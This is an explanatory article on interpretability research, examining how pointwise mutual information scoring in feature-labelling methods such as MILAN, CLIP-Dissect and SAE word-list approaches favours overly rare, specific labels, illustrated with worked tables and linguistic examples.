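# Statistical biases in scoring automated feature labels by mutual information

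## Feature labels, co-occurrence counts and mutual information

Automated feature labelling techniques attach short descriptions, such as "plural nouns", to the internal components of a neural network. A program records which inputs make a component active, then writes or selects words that fit those inputs. Some techniques, including MILAN and CLIP-Dissect (both for networks that process images), select the words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) or a close variant. Linguists have used PMI since about 1990 to find pairs of words that occur together more often than chance would explain, and they have measured its faults fairly thoroughly. It ranks rare items first, and it is unreliable when counts are small. Because the arithmetic is the same, there is good reason to expect the same faults in feature labels, and people who read those labels to judge a model may not know to look for them.

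### Features, labels and the inputs behind them

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. A feature is any of these numbers that a researcher might want to label. The obvious example is the activation of a single neuron, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows any quantity that takes one value for each input, including weighted combinations of neurons.

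Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Much current work therefore uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to reproduce one layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Each number on the list is a feature, usually easier to interpret than a neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs in which fewer than 60 features were nonzero at a time, out of 131,000 in one of the larger cases.

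There are far too many features for people to label by hand. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the prominent approach, which is to run the model over a large body of text, find the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and have a language model summarise what those passages share. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their version at about $200 per million features.

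The labels tend to be short and rather generic. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) counts 722 features from two language models, each with a short annotation by a domain expert. There are only 235 distinct annotations, and one of them, "plural nouns", covers 101 features. A label therefore names a category of inputs, which many features may share. Paulo and colleagues accordingly treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier, so a good label lets a reader tell the inputs that activate the feature from those that do not.

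Nobody can test a feature on every possible input, so the evidence for a label comes from a sample, called the probe set. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used about 500,000 tokens to write descriptions and about 500,000 more, from different articles, to test them. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate samples for these two steps because a label can overfit the sample it was based on.

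A feature's firing rate, the share of the probe set on which it is active, depends on the text as well as on the feature. In the 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, about 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%.

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly make up its exemplar set. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the paper that introduced MILAN, defines the set as all inputs on which the activation exceeds some threshold, but in practice keeps 15 images per neuron. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also includes weaker activations, taking up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. The choice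 of exemplars can bias a label before it is scored. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often gave concise, specific labels that missed the rest of what the feature responds to, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes gave labels too broad to be informative.

### The two-by-two table

Scoring a label requires knowing, for each input in the probe set, whether the feature is active and whether the label applies. A threshold on the activation determines whether the feature is active, while human raters, an annotated dataset or another model may judge whether the label applies. These yes-or-no values discard how strongly the feature activates and how well the label fits. Paulo and colleagues argue that little is lost for SAE features, because they are active so rarely that whether they are active should account for most of their variance.

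Inputs can be sorted into four groups by whether the feature is active and whether the label applies, and the sizes of the groups form a two-by-two table. Linguists use the same table for pairs of words. Evert (2011), in *Statistical Association and Multiword Expressions*, gives a small example from a passage about Mr. Pickwick chasing his hat. Of five segments of text, three contain "hat", two contain "over", and one contains both. Containing "hat" corresponds to the feature being active, and containing "over" to the label applying.

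Call the number of inputs N, the number on which the feature is active F, the number to which the label applies L, and the number with both O, the co-occurrence count. If feature and label had nothing to do with each other, the label would apply to the same share of the active inputs as of all inputs, namely L/N. The expected count is therefore

E = F × L / N

For the hat and "over" that makes 3 × 2 / 5, or 1.2, against an observed count of 1.

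Raw counts are misleading without this baseline. In the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "is to" occurs 260 times, which ranks it 133rd among all pairs of adjacent words. But "is" and "to" are so common that Evert calculates the pair would occur about 267 times if the words were ordered at random. Manning and Schütze (1999) give a less extreme case in the *Collocations* chapter of their textbook on statistical language processing. "New companies" occurs 8 times in 14.3 million words of the *New York Times*, compared with the 5.2 expected by chance, a difference that is not significant on a standard test.

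Now take a fictional feature of a language model that fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 passages, and four candidate labels for it. (Demurrage is the charge for holding a ship past its agreed time in port.)

| Label | Passages to which it applies (L) | Of these, passages with the feature active (O) |
|---|---|---|
| "formal writing" | 100,000 | 950 |
| "legal documents" | 2,000 | 800 |
| "maritime salvage law" | 20 | 18 |
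| "demurrage" | 1 | 1 |

"Formal writing" covers nearly all the text that activates the feature, but also a great deal that doesn't. "Demurrage" fits only one passage. Most readers would presumably choose "legal documents", but PMI ranks the four labels strictly from narrowest to broadest. The firing rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, too high, since Paulo and colleagues put the share of relevant contexts that activate an SAE feature at under 0.01%.

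For "legal documents" the remaining cells follow by subtraction. Expected counts stand in brackets.

| | Label applies | Label does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 800 (2) | 200 (998) | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 1,200 (1,998) | 997,800 (997,002) | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

### Pointwise mutual information

PMI is the logarithm of the observed co-occurrence rate divided by the rate under independence. With P for the share of the probe set,

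PMI = log₂ [ P(feature and label) / (P(feature) × P(label)) ] = log₂ (O / E)

For "legal documents" the expected count is 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2, the ratio is 800 / 2 = 400, and the PMI is log₂ 400, or 8.64 bits. The PMI rises by one bit each time the ratio doubles. A PMI of zero means that the feature and label coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they coincide less often. The PMI is 0.63 bits for "new companies" and −0.26 bits for the hat and "over".

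The formula goes back to Robert Fano's *Transmission of Information* (1961). Kenneth Church of Bell Laboratories and Patrick Hanks of the publisher Collins brought it to dictionary-making in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990). They wanted a cheaper and more objective substitute for a method from psychology, in which a few thousand people each wrote down a word in response to each of 200 prompts. They instead counted how often one word follows another within a window of five words in newswire text, and compared that with chance. In 15 million words from the Associated Press, "doctors" occurred 1,105 times, "nurses" 241 times, and the two together 30 times, which gives 10.7 bits. "Doctor" followed by "with" scored 0.96 bits. They found that, as a very rough rule, pairs above 3 bits tended to be interesting.

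Lexicographers could use these scores to decide what to look at first. The same newswire had 666 lines containing "save", and lexicographers at the time went through such printouts with coloured pens. In the table of scores, "from" stood out because it followed "save" about 21 times as often as expected by chance. *Webster's Ninth New Collegiate Dictionary* did not explicitly mention this pattern in its entry for the verb.

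Church and Hanks called their measure the association ratio. Unlike PMI, it depends on word order. In one sample, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. A feature and a label have no order, so this difference doesn't matter for labelling. Their cautions are more relevant. They left out every pair that occurred five times or fewer because the score is unstable at very small counts, though they admitted that the cutoff was arbitrary. They also pointed out that the score reflects only how words are distributed. It is higher for "set … for" than for "set … down", though the first pair is less interesting because its meaning follows from its parts. Similarly, a label can score well and still describe its feature poorly.

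### Precision, recall and averaged mutual information

Several simpler ratios can be calculated from the same table. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of when the feature will be active, so precision is the share of inputs with the label on which the feature is active, O / L. For "legal documents" it is 800 / 2,000, or 0.40. Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that have the label, O / F, or 0.80 in the example. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that have both divided by the number that have at least one, O / (F + L − O), which is 800 / 2,200, or 0.36.

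Oikarinen and colleagues show how these measures differ using six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on the pets. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. Precision alone cannot distinguish "dog" from "pet", and recall alone cannot distinguish "animal" from "pet", but intersection over union is 1 only for "pet".

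PMI has a close connection with both precision and recall. Manning and Schütze write it in equivalent forms that, for a feature and a label, amount to this:

PMI = log₂ (recall / label frequency) = log₂ (precision / firing rate)

Label frequency is the share of the probe set to which the label applies, which is 0.002 for "legal documents". The ratio is 400 whether calculated as 0.80 / 0.002 or as 0.40 / 0.001.

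PMI covers one cell of the table, the one where the feature is active and the label applies, while averaged mutual information covers all four. Each cell has its own PMI, the logarithm of its observed count over its expected count. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (Effenberger, 2013) defines mutual information as the expected value of these PMIs, so each cell is weighted by how often it occurs. The calculation for "legal documents" is as follows.

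| Cell | Share of passages | PMI of the cell (bits) | Product (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, label applies | 0.0008 | 8.64 | 0.00692 |
| Active, label does not apply | 0.0002 | −2.32 | −0.00046 |
| Inactive, label applies | 0.0012 | −0.74 | −0.00088 |
| Inactive, label does not apply | 0.9978 | 0.0012 | 0.00115 |
| Averaged mutual information | | | 0.0067 |

The same label on the same feature thus has a PMI of 8.64 bits and an averaged mutual information of 0.0067 bits. The second figure is small because it cannot exceed the feature's entropy, which is the average uncertainty about whether the feature fires. A feature that fires once in a thousand passages is nearly always off, so its entropy is only 0.0114 bits per passage. Knowing whether a passage is a legal document removes about 59% of that uncertainty.

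Unlike averaged mutual information, PMI can be negative. A label that is absent whenever the feature fires can therefore have high averaged mutual information, and only the PMI shows that the association is negative. Averaged mutual information also weights each cell by its frequency, which PMI does not, so a coincidence on one passage in a million adds very little to the average even when the ratio is large.

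The names are easy to confuse. Fano used "mutual information" for the pointwise quantity and called the average its expectation. Information theorists now use "mutual information" for the average, and *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, a textbook appendix, notes the confusion in a footnote. Corpus linguists often kept Fano's usage. In Evert's list of formulas, "MI" is PMI, and "average-MI" is the sum over four cells without the division by N, which would be about 6,720 for "legal documents". The same ambiguity occurs in neuron labelling. MILAN stands for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons", but the score in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* is PMI.

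## How labelling methods compute the score

PMI compares the probability that a label applies when the feature is active with the probability that it applies overall. In the shipping example, both probabilities came from counting passages, but the labelling methods that use mutual information get them from models. MILAN uses a captioning model and a language model, CLIP-Dissect uses a model that matches images with text, and a method for sparse autoencoders uses a language model's own weights. These substitutions change what the score measures, in some cases quite a lot.

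### MILAN

MILAN begins with the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Neurons in image networks usually respond to part of a picture, so MILAN also marks the regions of each image where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. It then searches for a free-text description of what these regions have in common, such as "dog noses" or "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

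Both of its probabilities concern what people would write. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* defines p(description given exemplars) as the probability that a person would describe the marked regions in those words, and p(description) as the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. To estimate them, the MILAN team paid online workers to describe the exemplar sets of about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks. Three people described each set, which gave some 60,000 descriptions. Labelling a new neuron then takes four steps:

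1. A captioning model trained on these descriptions takes in the 15 images and their marked regions. It writes a description one word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability. The product of the word probabilities is p(description given exemplars).
2. A language model trained on the same descriptions, but without the images, gives p(description) in the same way.
3. A beam search through the captioning model keeps the 50 most probable partial descriptions at each step, and ends with 50 complete candidates.
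4. Weighted PMI ranks the candidates, and the highest becomes the label:

weighted PMI = log p(description given exemplars) − λ log p(description), with λ = 0.2

Label frequency here therefore depends on how people word their descriptions, not on how many images a label fits. "Dogs" and "canines" apply to the same images, but people write "canines" much less often. If their choice between the two words doesn't depend on the neuron, both probabilities are lower for "canines" by the same factor. Plain PMI (λ = 1) then gives the two labels the same score, while λ = 0.2 gives "dogs" a higher score.

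PMI is weighted because plain PMI tended to produce disfluent text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* attributes this to the p(description) term, which discourages common function words such as "the". PMI subtracts the logarithm of this term, so it penalizes text to which the language model assigns high probability, as it does to fluent English. PMI is a sum over words, and each word adds the logarithm of its probability with the images divided by its probability without them. After "the edge of", both models give "the" about the same probability, so it adds almost nothing. An ungrammatical sequence like "edge wheels" can add a great deal. The language model gives "wheels" a tiny probability in that position, so the ratio can be large even if the captioning model's probability is only slightly higher in absolute terms.

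At λ = 0.2 most of this effect disappears. A description that is 1,000 times rarer than another gains a factor of 1,000 from its rarity under plain PMI, but only a factor of about 4 under MILAN's version. The beam search also limits rare descriptions, which can be chosen only if the captioning model ranks them among the 50 most likely. Together, the low λ and the beam search make MILAN much closer to ordinary captioning than its full name suggests.

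The MILAN team compared the mutual-information score with the captioning model alone, which is the same as setting λ to zero. They measured agreement with the human descriptions by BERTScore, which is higher when the numerical representations of two texts' words are more alike. In each case they trained on the other networks and tested on the one named.

| Network and its training images | Captioning alone | MILAN | Annotators with one another |
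|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .30 | .31 | .17 |

MILAN does better on all four networks, though by only .01 on the last. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* cites this as justification for using PMI as the objective. That seems too strong, because the comparison shows that a mild correction for common wording helps when choosing among 50 captions, but does not test plain PMI.

 

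A label can also agree with annotators without describing the neuron correctly. MILAN's descriptions agreed with the annotators' more than the annotators' agreed with one another, possibly because MILAN's are plainer. They average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's, and use about 1,000 distinct words, compared with 4,600. A short, typical phrase tends to be closer to several people's descriptions than those are to each other. Some of MILAN's failures are vague labels, such as "similar color patterns" for a neuron that a person labelled "sea life".

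### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, dispensed with the annotators. Their method relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its training pushes the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The user supplies a set of probe images, which need no annotations, and a list of candidate labels, normally the 20,000 most common English words. The weighted PMI version then works as follows:

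1. For every image and every label, take the inner product of the two embeddings, which is larger when they match better.
2. For each image, turn these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total. This gives p(label given image), and the probabilities of all the labels on the list sum to one.
3. Multiply p(label given image) over the 28 images that activate the neuron most. The product, p(label given neuron), stands for the probability that the label fits all 28.
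4. Average p(label given neuron) over all the neurons in the layer to get p(label).
5. Compute log p(label given neuron) − λ log p(label), with λ = 0.6, and choose the label with the highest result.

Labels on the list share a fixed total probability, so adding a near-synonym lowers the probability of the word it resembles. A label can also get the highest score without applying to any probe image. Oikarinen and Weng tested this with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. A method that counts co-occurrences could not do this, because the count for every one of those labels is zero.

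The multiplication in step 3 is fragile, since one image that doesn't match can ruin an otherwise good label. It is also unclear how many images should count as exemplars. SoftWPMI, the version that Oikarinen and Weng recommend, therefore treats membership of the exemplar set as uncertain. It uses 100 images and gives each a membership probability m, which falls steadily from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. Each image contributes the factor

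1 + m × (p(label given image) − 1)

which equals p(label given image) when m is 1, and has no effect on the product when m is 0. SoftWPMI sets λ to 1, so in form it is plain PMI.

To compare scores, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Each neuron in that layer stands for one class, so the correct label is known. They tested two alternatives to mutual information. Cosine similarity compares the neuron's activations directly with CLIP's match scores. Rank reordering rearranges the activations to match CLIP's ranking of the images for a label, then measures how much the activations have changed. The table gives accuracy with the 1,000 class names as candidates. The last column gives the average similarity in meaning between the chosen and correct labels, with 20,000 words as candidates.

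| Score | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet | ImageNet and Broden | Average accuracy | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 0.258 |
| Rank reordering | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 68.4% | 0.426 |
| Weighted PMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 61.2% | 0.448 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 0.453 |

SoftWPMI has the best averages, but it is hard to attribute them to mutual information. Weighted PMI is less accurate than rank reordering, which doesn't use information theory, and does better only on similarity of meaning. SoftWPMI also differs from weighted PMI in the number of images, the soft membership, the value of λ and the constant that multiplies the inner products before the softmax, and the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the settings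 for weighted PMI by how well those settings worked on this same layer.

CLIP-Dissect performs less well on ordinary neurons. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng found its labels a good match for 65.5% on average. They note that it sometimes gives low-level neurons labels that are too high-level. They also found many of MILAN's labels too generic, such as "vehicles" for a neuron that responds to buses, though this was their own subjective rating of a competing method.

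### A ceiling and a floor

CLIP-Dissect's way of estimating p(label) puts a ceiling on the score. Suppose that the layer has K neurons. At λ = 1,

score = log₂ p(label given this neuron) − log₂ (sum of p(label given neuron) over the layer / K)

= log₂ K + log₂ (this neuron's share of the sum)

The sum includes this neuron, so its share can't exceed 1 and the score can't exceed log₂ K. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, the maximum is 11 bits. The score has the same form as log₂ (precision / firing rate), with the share in place of precision and 1/K in place of the firing rate.

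Since only the share matters, a label can fit a neuron badly and still score close to the ceiling, provided that it fits every other neuron worse. For example, if "dogs" has a probability of 0.01 for this neuron, the same for one other neuron, and practically zero for the rest, its share is one half and it scores 10 bits. If "upholstery" has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ for this neuron, but its probabilities for the other neurons add up to just 10⁻¹², its share is 0.99. It therefore scores higher, at 10.99 bits, despite being 100 million times less probable for this neuron. At λ = 0.6, "dogs" would score much higher than "upholstery", because the formula then gives some weight to how well the label fits this neuron.

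A label also scores lower when it fits several neurons equally well. If a layer had 101 features for plural nouns, as in the annotated set described earlier, each would have a share of 1/101, and "plural nouns" would score 6.7 bits below the ceiling for each of them. The test on ResNet-50 couldn't reveal this problem because each of the 1,000 neurons corresponded to a different class.

SoftWPMI uses λ = 1 and so looks exposed to all this, but soft membership gives it a good deal of protection. The factor for each image can be rewritten as

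(1 − m) + m × p(label given image)

which is never less than 1 − m. The floor is 0.002 for the most activating image and 0.03 for the hundredth. It works like smoothing, the practice of adding a small constant to counts so that a single zero doesn't decide the result.

With 20,000 candidate labels, the average label has a probability of 1/20,000, or 0.00005, on any image. The floor is 40 to 600 times higher. Suppose a label is eight times as probable as average on the images it fits, and has average probability on all the images of the other 2,047 neurons. The table shows its score at λ = 1 if it fits only the four most activating images, and if it fits all 100.

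| Images that the label fits | Score without soft membership | Score with soft membership |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 10.4 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 100 of 100 | 11.0 bits | 4.7 bits |

Without the floor, a label that fits four images scores nearly as high as one that fits all of them. The floor makes this gap wide and keeps both scores far below the ceiling. It offers less protection as the list of candidates gets shorter, because the average probability rises while the floor stays the same.

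### Words for sparse autoencoder features

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied mutual information to the features of a language model in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct and looked for the ten words that best explain each feature.

They were trying to solve a problem they call frequency bias. A text usually has one topic but many local patterns of wording, so the passages that activate a feature most strongly often share a phrase that obscures the topic. For one feature, the five most activating passages all contained the same instruction, "Provide step". This problem is more or less the opposite of PMI's rarity preference, because common patterns hide less common ones.

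Their solution is to search a fixed vocabulary instead of a collection of passages. The starting point is the set of words that has the greatest mutual information with whatever knowledge the feature encodes. Wu and colleagues then assume that the feature's own vector is practically the only one that expresses this knowledge, which reduces the objective to choosing the words that maximise

the sum over the chosen words of p(word given feature) × log p(feature given word)

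Both probabilities come from the inner product of the feature's vector with the word's output embedding, the vector the model uses to compute how likely the word is to come next. A softmax over the vocabulary gives p(word given feature), and a softmax over all features gives p(feature given word). The second softmax lowers the score of words that match every feature, much as CLIP-Dissect's average over neurons does. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that this is needed because frequent words often have unusually long embeddings, which would otherwise put them at the top of many lists.

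The method computes these scores without running any text through the model, so there is no probe set, firing rate or co-occurrence count. It can therefore label features that never fire in the available text. But the words reflect what a feature makes the model likely to write, which may not be what activates the feature.

The derivation also has problems. If only one vector can express the knowledge, the words have no uncertainty to remove, and the mutual information is zero whichever words are chosen. In the final formula, no term in the sum can be greater than zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, and a word with almost no connection to the feature comes very close to that maximum. For example, a word with p(word given feature) of 0.01 and p(feature given word) of 0.5 contributes −0.01, while an unrelated word with probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.00001 scores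 higher, at about −0.00002. Many of the published word lists are coherent, so the program presumably doesn't rank words the way the formula implies.

To evaluate the lists, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarise each one in a phrase. In a separate session, the same model judged whether the words represented the phrase well, choosing from "yes", "probably", "maybe" and "no". "Yes" and "probably" counted as success. Among features that fired on the validation text, the success rate was 67.4%, compared with 59.2% for a baseline that used the most activating passages and 38.8% for one that also masked the less important words in them. Across all features, the success rate was 67.0%, while the baselines' rates were 23.2% and 15.1%, largely because many features never fired and so the baselines had no passages to use for them.

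These rates measure how often a list of ten words fits the summary that a language model wrote to fit it. The judge did not see any text on which the feature was active or have to predict when it would be, so a coherent list with no relation to the feature would pass. A list may not even need to be coherent, since a language model can find a theme in almost anything. One published list consists of "best", "question", "contributing", "mind", "jazz", "stake", "critics", "critique", "kids" and "awareness", which GPT-4o-mini summarised as the impact of jazz music on youth and critical awareness.

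A second experiment is more informative because it depends on what the features do. Wu and colleagues used the labels to pick out 141 safety-related features and kept them switched on while the model answered jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to break its safety rules. This lowered the attacks' success rate from 81.6% to 73.2%, while using the baselines' labels had little or no effect. So the labels seem to carry some information about the features' effects, although reminding the model to respond responsibly worked equally well, at 73.0%.

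### How common mutual-information scoring is

Few labelling methods use mutual-information scoring, and it is rare for language models. The usual practice in 2025 and 2026 is to have a language model write the label and then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats labelling by a language model as the classical pipeline. Shu and colleagues' survey lists mutual information as one of four ways to explain SAE features, but its only example is the method of Wu, one of its lead authors.

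*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three common ways to score a label by prediction. In simulation, a language model uses the label to estimate the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true values. In detection, the model predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it does the same for individual tokens within a passage. None of these scores includes a term for how rare the label is.

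Other recent papers use different procedures but do not return to mutual information. *DECODE* (2026) collects three independently generated explanations for each feature of Gemma 2 9B and gives each explanation three scores. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a Gemini model write descriptions of up to 20 words, then asks it to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses agents that propose an explanation, test it on adversarial cases and revise it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) works from the model's weights, as Wu and colleagues did, but checks whether the ten tokens a feature most promotes resemble one another.

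Prediction scores also have faults. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model had to tell correctly marked passages from wrongly marked ones. The wrongly marked passages had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for the correctly marked ones. A rule that counted marks and ignored the label reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

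Mutual information has persisted more in work on images. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024) modifies MILAN's captioning model and keeps its PMI objective. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) uses SoftWPMI and a version of CLIP trained for mammography to label neurons in networks that read mammograms. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) uses CLIP-Dissect as a baseline outside vision, replacing the images with short texts and CLIP with a text encoder but keeping SoftWPMI at its default settings.

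The largest of these applications is *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025). It used CLIP-Dissect to label 65,536 SAE features of an image model, and treated the winning label's score as a measure of each feature's interpretability. Features with a low total for interpretability and steerability (how reliably a feature pushes a model's output towards its label) were considered for deletion. There were 1,197 candidate labels, or about one for every 55 features. A feature's score falls when other features fit the same label, so a clear feature with many near-duplicates could look uninterpretable and be deleted.

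## Why pointwise mutual information prefers labels that are too specific

For the fictional shipping feature, PMI ranks "demurrage" above "legal documents", although "demurrage" fits only one passage in a million. The PMI formula itself favors rare labels, so even perfect data would not change the ranking, though small counts also cause errors. If the probe set were a million times larger and every share stayed the same, "demurrage" would apply to a million passages, and the feature would be active on all of them. The label would still cover only a thousandth of the passages that activate the feature, and it would still have the highest PMI of the four labels.

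### Ranking by precision alone

The cause is easiest to see in one of the equivalent forms of PMI:

PMI = log₂ precision − log₂ firing rate

A feature's firing rate is the same for every candidate label, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order. Ranking a feature's labels by PMI is therefore the same as ranking them by precision.

Linguists have used this identity. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019), a study of noun compounds, compares the PMI of one word with each of two others. The log probability of the shared word appears in both scores, so the study drops it and compares the conditional probabilities directly.

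Here are the four labels again, with their precision and recall.

| Label | Precision | Recall | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "formal writing" | .0095 | .95 | 3.25 |
| "legal documents" | .40 | .80 | 8.64 |
| "maritime salvage law" | .90 | .018 | 9.81 |
| "demurrage" | 1 | .001 | 9.97 |

PMI follows precision in every row of the table. From "legal documents" to "maritime salvage law", recall drops from 80% to under 2%, but PMI rises by 1.17 bits.

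Recall has no influence on PMI, even though PMI also equals log₂ (recall / label frequency), because a narrower label also has a lower label frequency, which makes up for the lost recall. Narrowing the label from "formal writing" to "demurrage" divides recall by 950, which lowers PMI by 9.89 bits, but it also divides label frequency by 100,000, which raises PMI by 16.61 bits. If a label lost half of its inputs at random, its recall and frequency would both halve, and its PMI would not change.

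### Why narrower labels tie or win

Suppose that a feature responds to exactly one concept. The label for that concept has perfect precision and perfect recall. Any narrower label inside the concept has perfect precision as well, so it gets the same PMI. In the six-picture example from Oikarinen and colleagues, "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have a PMI of 1 bit, although "cat" covers only one of the three pictures that activate the neuron. "Animal" has a PMI of zero. PMI correctly rejects the label that is too broad, but it has no way to choose between the right label and the ones that are too narrow. (Oikarinen and colleagues built a test of scoring methods around this failure.)

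The precision of a label is the average of the precisions of its parts, weighted by their size. For real features, the parts rarely all have the same precision. When they differ, at least one part is above the average, and a label for that part has a higher PMI than the label for the whole.

Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 legal documents are contracts, and that the feature is active on 540 of these and on 260 of the other 1,400 documents. "Contracts" then has a precision of 0.90 and a PMI of 9.81 bits, compared with 8.64 for "legal documents". Some contracts will activate the feature more reliably than others, so a label for just those contracts would have a higher PMI still. Narrowing the label can keep raising PMI until precision reaches 1, and any label that fits only a single active passage already has a precision of 1.

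Not every rare label scores well. A label for the other 1,400 documents would have a PMI of only 7.54 bits, and a rare label that never applies when the feature is active would never be chosen. But a search picks the highest-scoring label, and with thousands of narrow candidates, some will probably apply only to inputs that activate the feature.

How specific the winning label is therefore depends a good deal on the candidate labels. CLIP-Dissect normally uses a list of the 20,000 most common English words, which probably doesn't include "demurrage". A method that writes its own phrases has no such limit unless another part of the procedure imposes one, as the beam search does in MILAN.

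### Examples from real text

Manning and Schütze give an example in *Collocations* where the counts are far too large for sampling error to matter. They look for the French translation of "house" in matched English and French sentences from Canadian parliamentary debates. The right answer is "chambre", but "communes" also turns up often because "house" mostly occurs in "House of Commons", which is "Chambre des communes" in French. If "house" is the feature and the French words are candidate labels, the figures are as follows.

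| French word | Sentence pairs that also contain "house" | Precision | Recall | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chambre" | 31,950 | .87 | .73 | 4.1 |
| "communes" | 4,974 | .92 | .11 | 4.2 |

PMI wrongly ranks "communes" above "chambre" as a translation of "house" because "communes" has five points higher precision, even though "chambre" accounts for more than six times as many of the sentences with "house". As *Collocations* points out, "communes" does reduce uncertainty about "house" by more than "chambre" does, but that doesn't make it the better translation.

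A better-known example comes from search engines, which sometimes add related words to a user's query. Role and Nadif take it from a textbook by Croft, Metzler and Strohman in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* (2011). In a collection of news stories, the words with the highest PMI for "tropical" included "trmm", "itto", "ortuno", "kuroshio" and "biofunction". The collection also contained "forest", "tree", "rain" and "island", which most people would think of first. Croft and colleagues concluded that the rare words were unlikely to help with many queries.

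The first two are presumably the Tropical Rainfall Measuring Mission, a satellite, and the International Tropical Timber Organization. A story that uses either abbreviation very likely spells out the name, and so contains "tropical", whereas a story that mentions a forest usually has nothing to do with the tropics. "Forest" therefore has low precision, no matter how many of the stories about the tropics it appears in. Some of the rare words may also be on the list by chance, since they probably occur in only a handful of stories, so this example shows the preference for rarity less clearly than "communes" does.

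Role and Nadif's example is "football", in a corpus of Wikipedia titles and categories. The words with the highest PMI are "midfielder", "midfielders", "cornerbacks" and "goalkeepers", none of which describes football as a whole. "League", "clubs" and "players" are not in the top eleven, although they lead the list under a variant of PMI that gives more weight to frequent pairs. The scores range only from 5.58 bits for "midfielder" to 5.26 for "quarterbacks" in eleventh place. Because "football" is in every pair, this gap comes only from precision. The precision of "quarterbacks" is about 80% of that of "midfielder", so small differences in precision decide the order.

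A lexicographer or search engineer can skip "trmm" in such a list. But a program that keeps only the top candidate would label a feature for the tropics "trmm", and the reader would never see "forest".

### Comparing scores across features

The firing rate makes no difference when comparing labels for the same feature, but it matters a great deal when comparing scores across features. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the highest PMI any label can reach is −log₂ of the firing rate. This maximum is 9.97 bits for a feature active on 0.1% of inputs, but only 3.32 bits for one active on 10%.

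*Collocations* makes the same point about pairs of words that only occur together, whose PMI rises as they get rarer. Manning and Schütze conclude that PMI is a good measure of independence but a bad measure of dependence. A PMI of zero means the words are independent, however common they are, while the score for a perfect match depends on how rare the words are.

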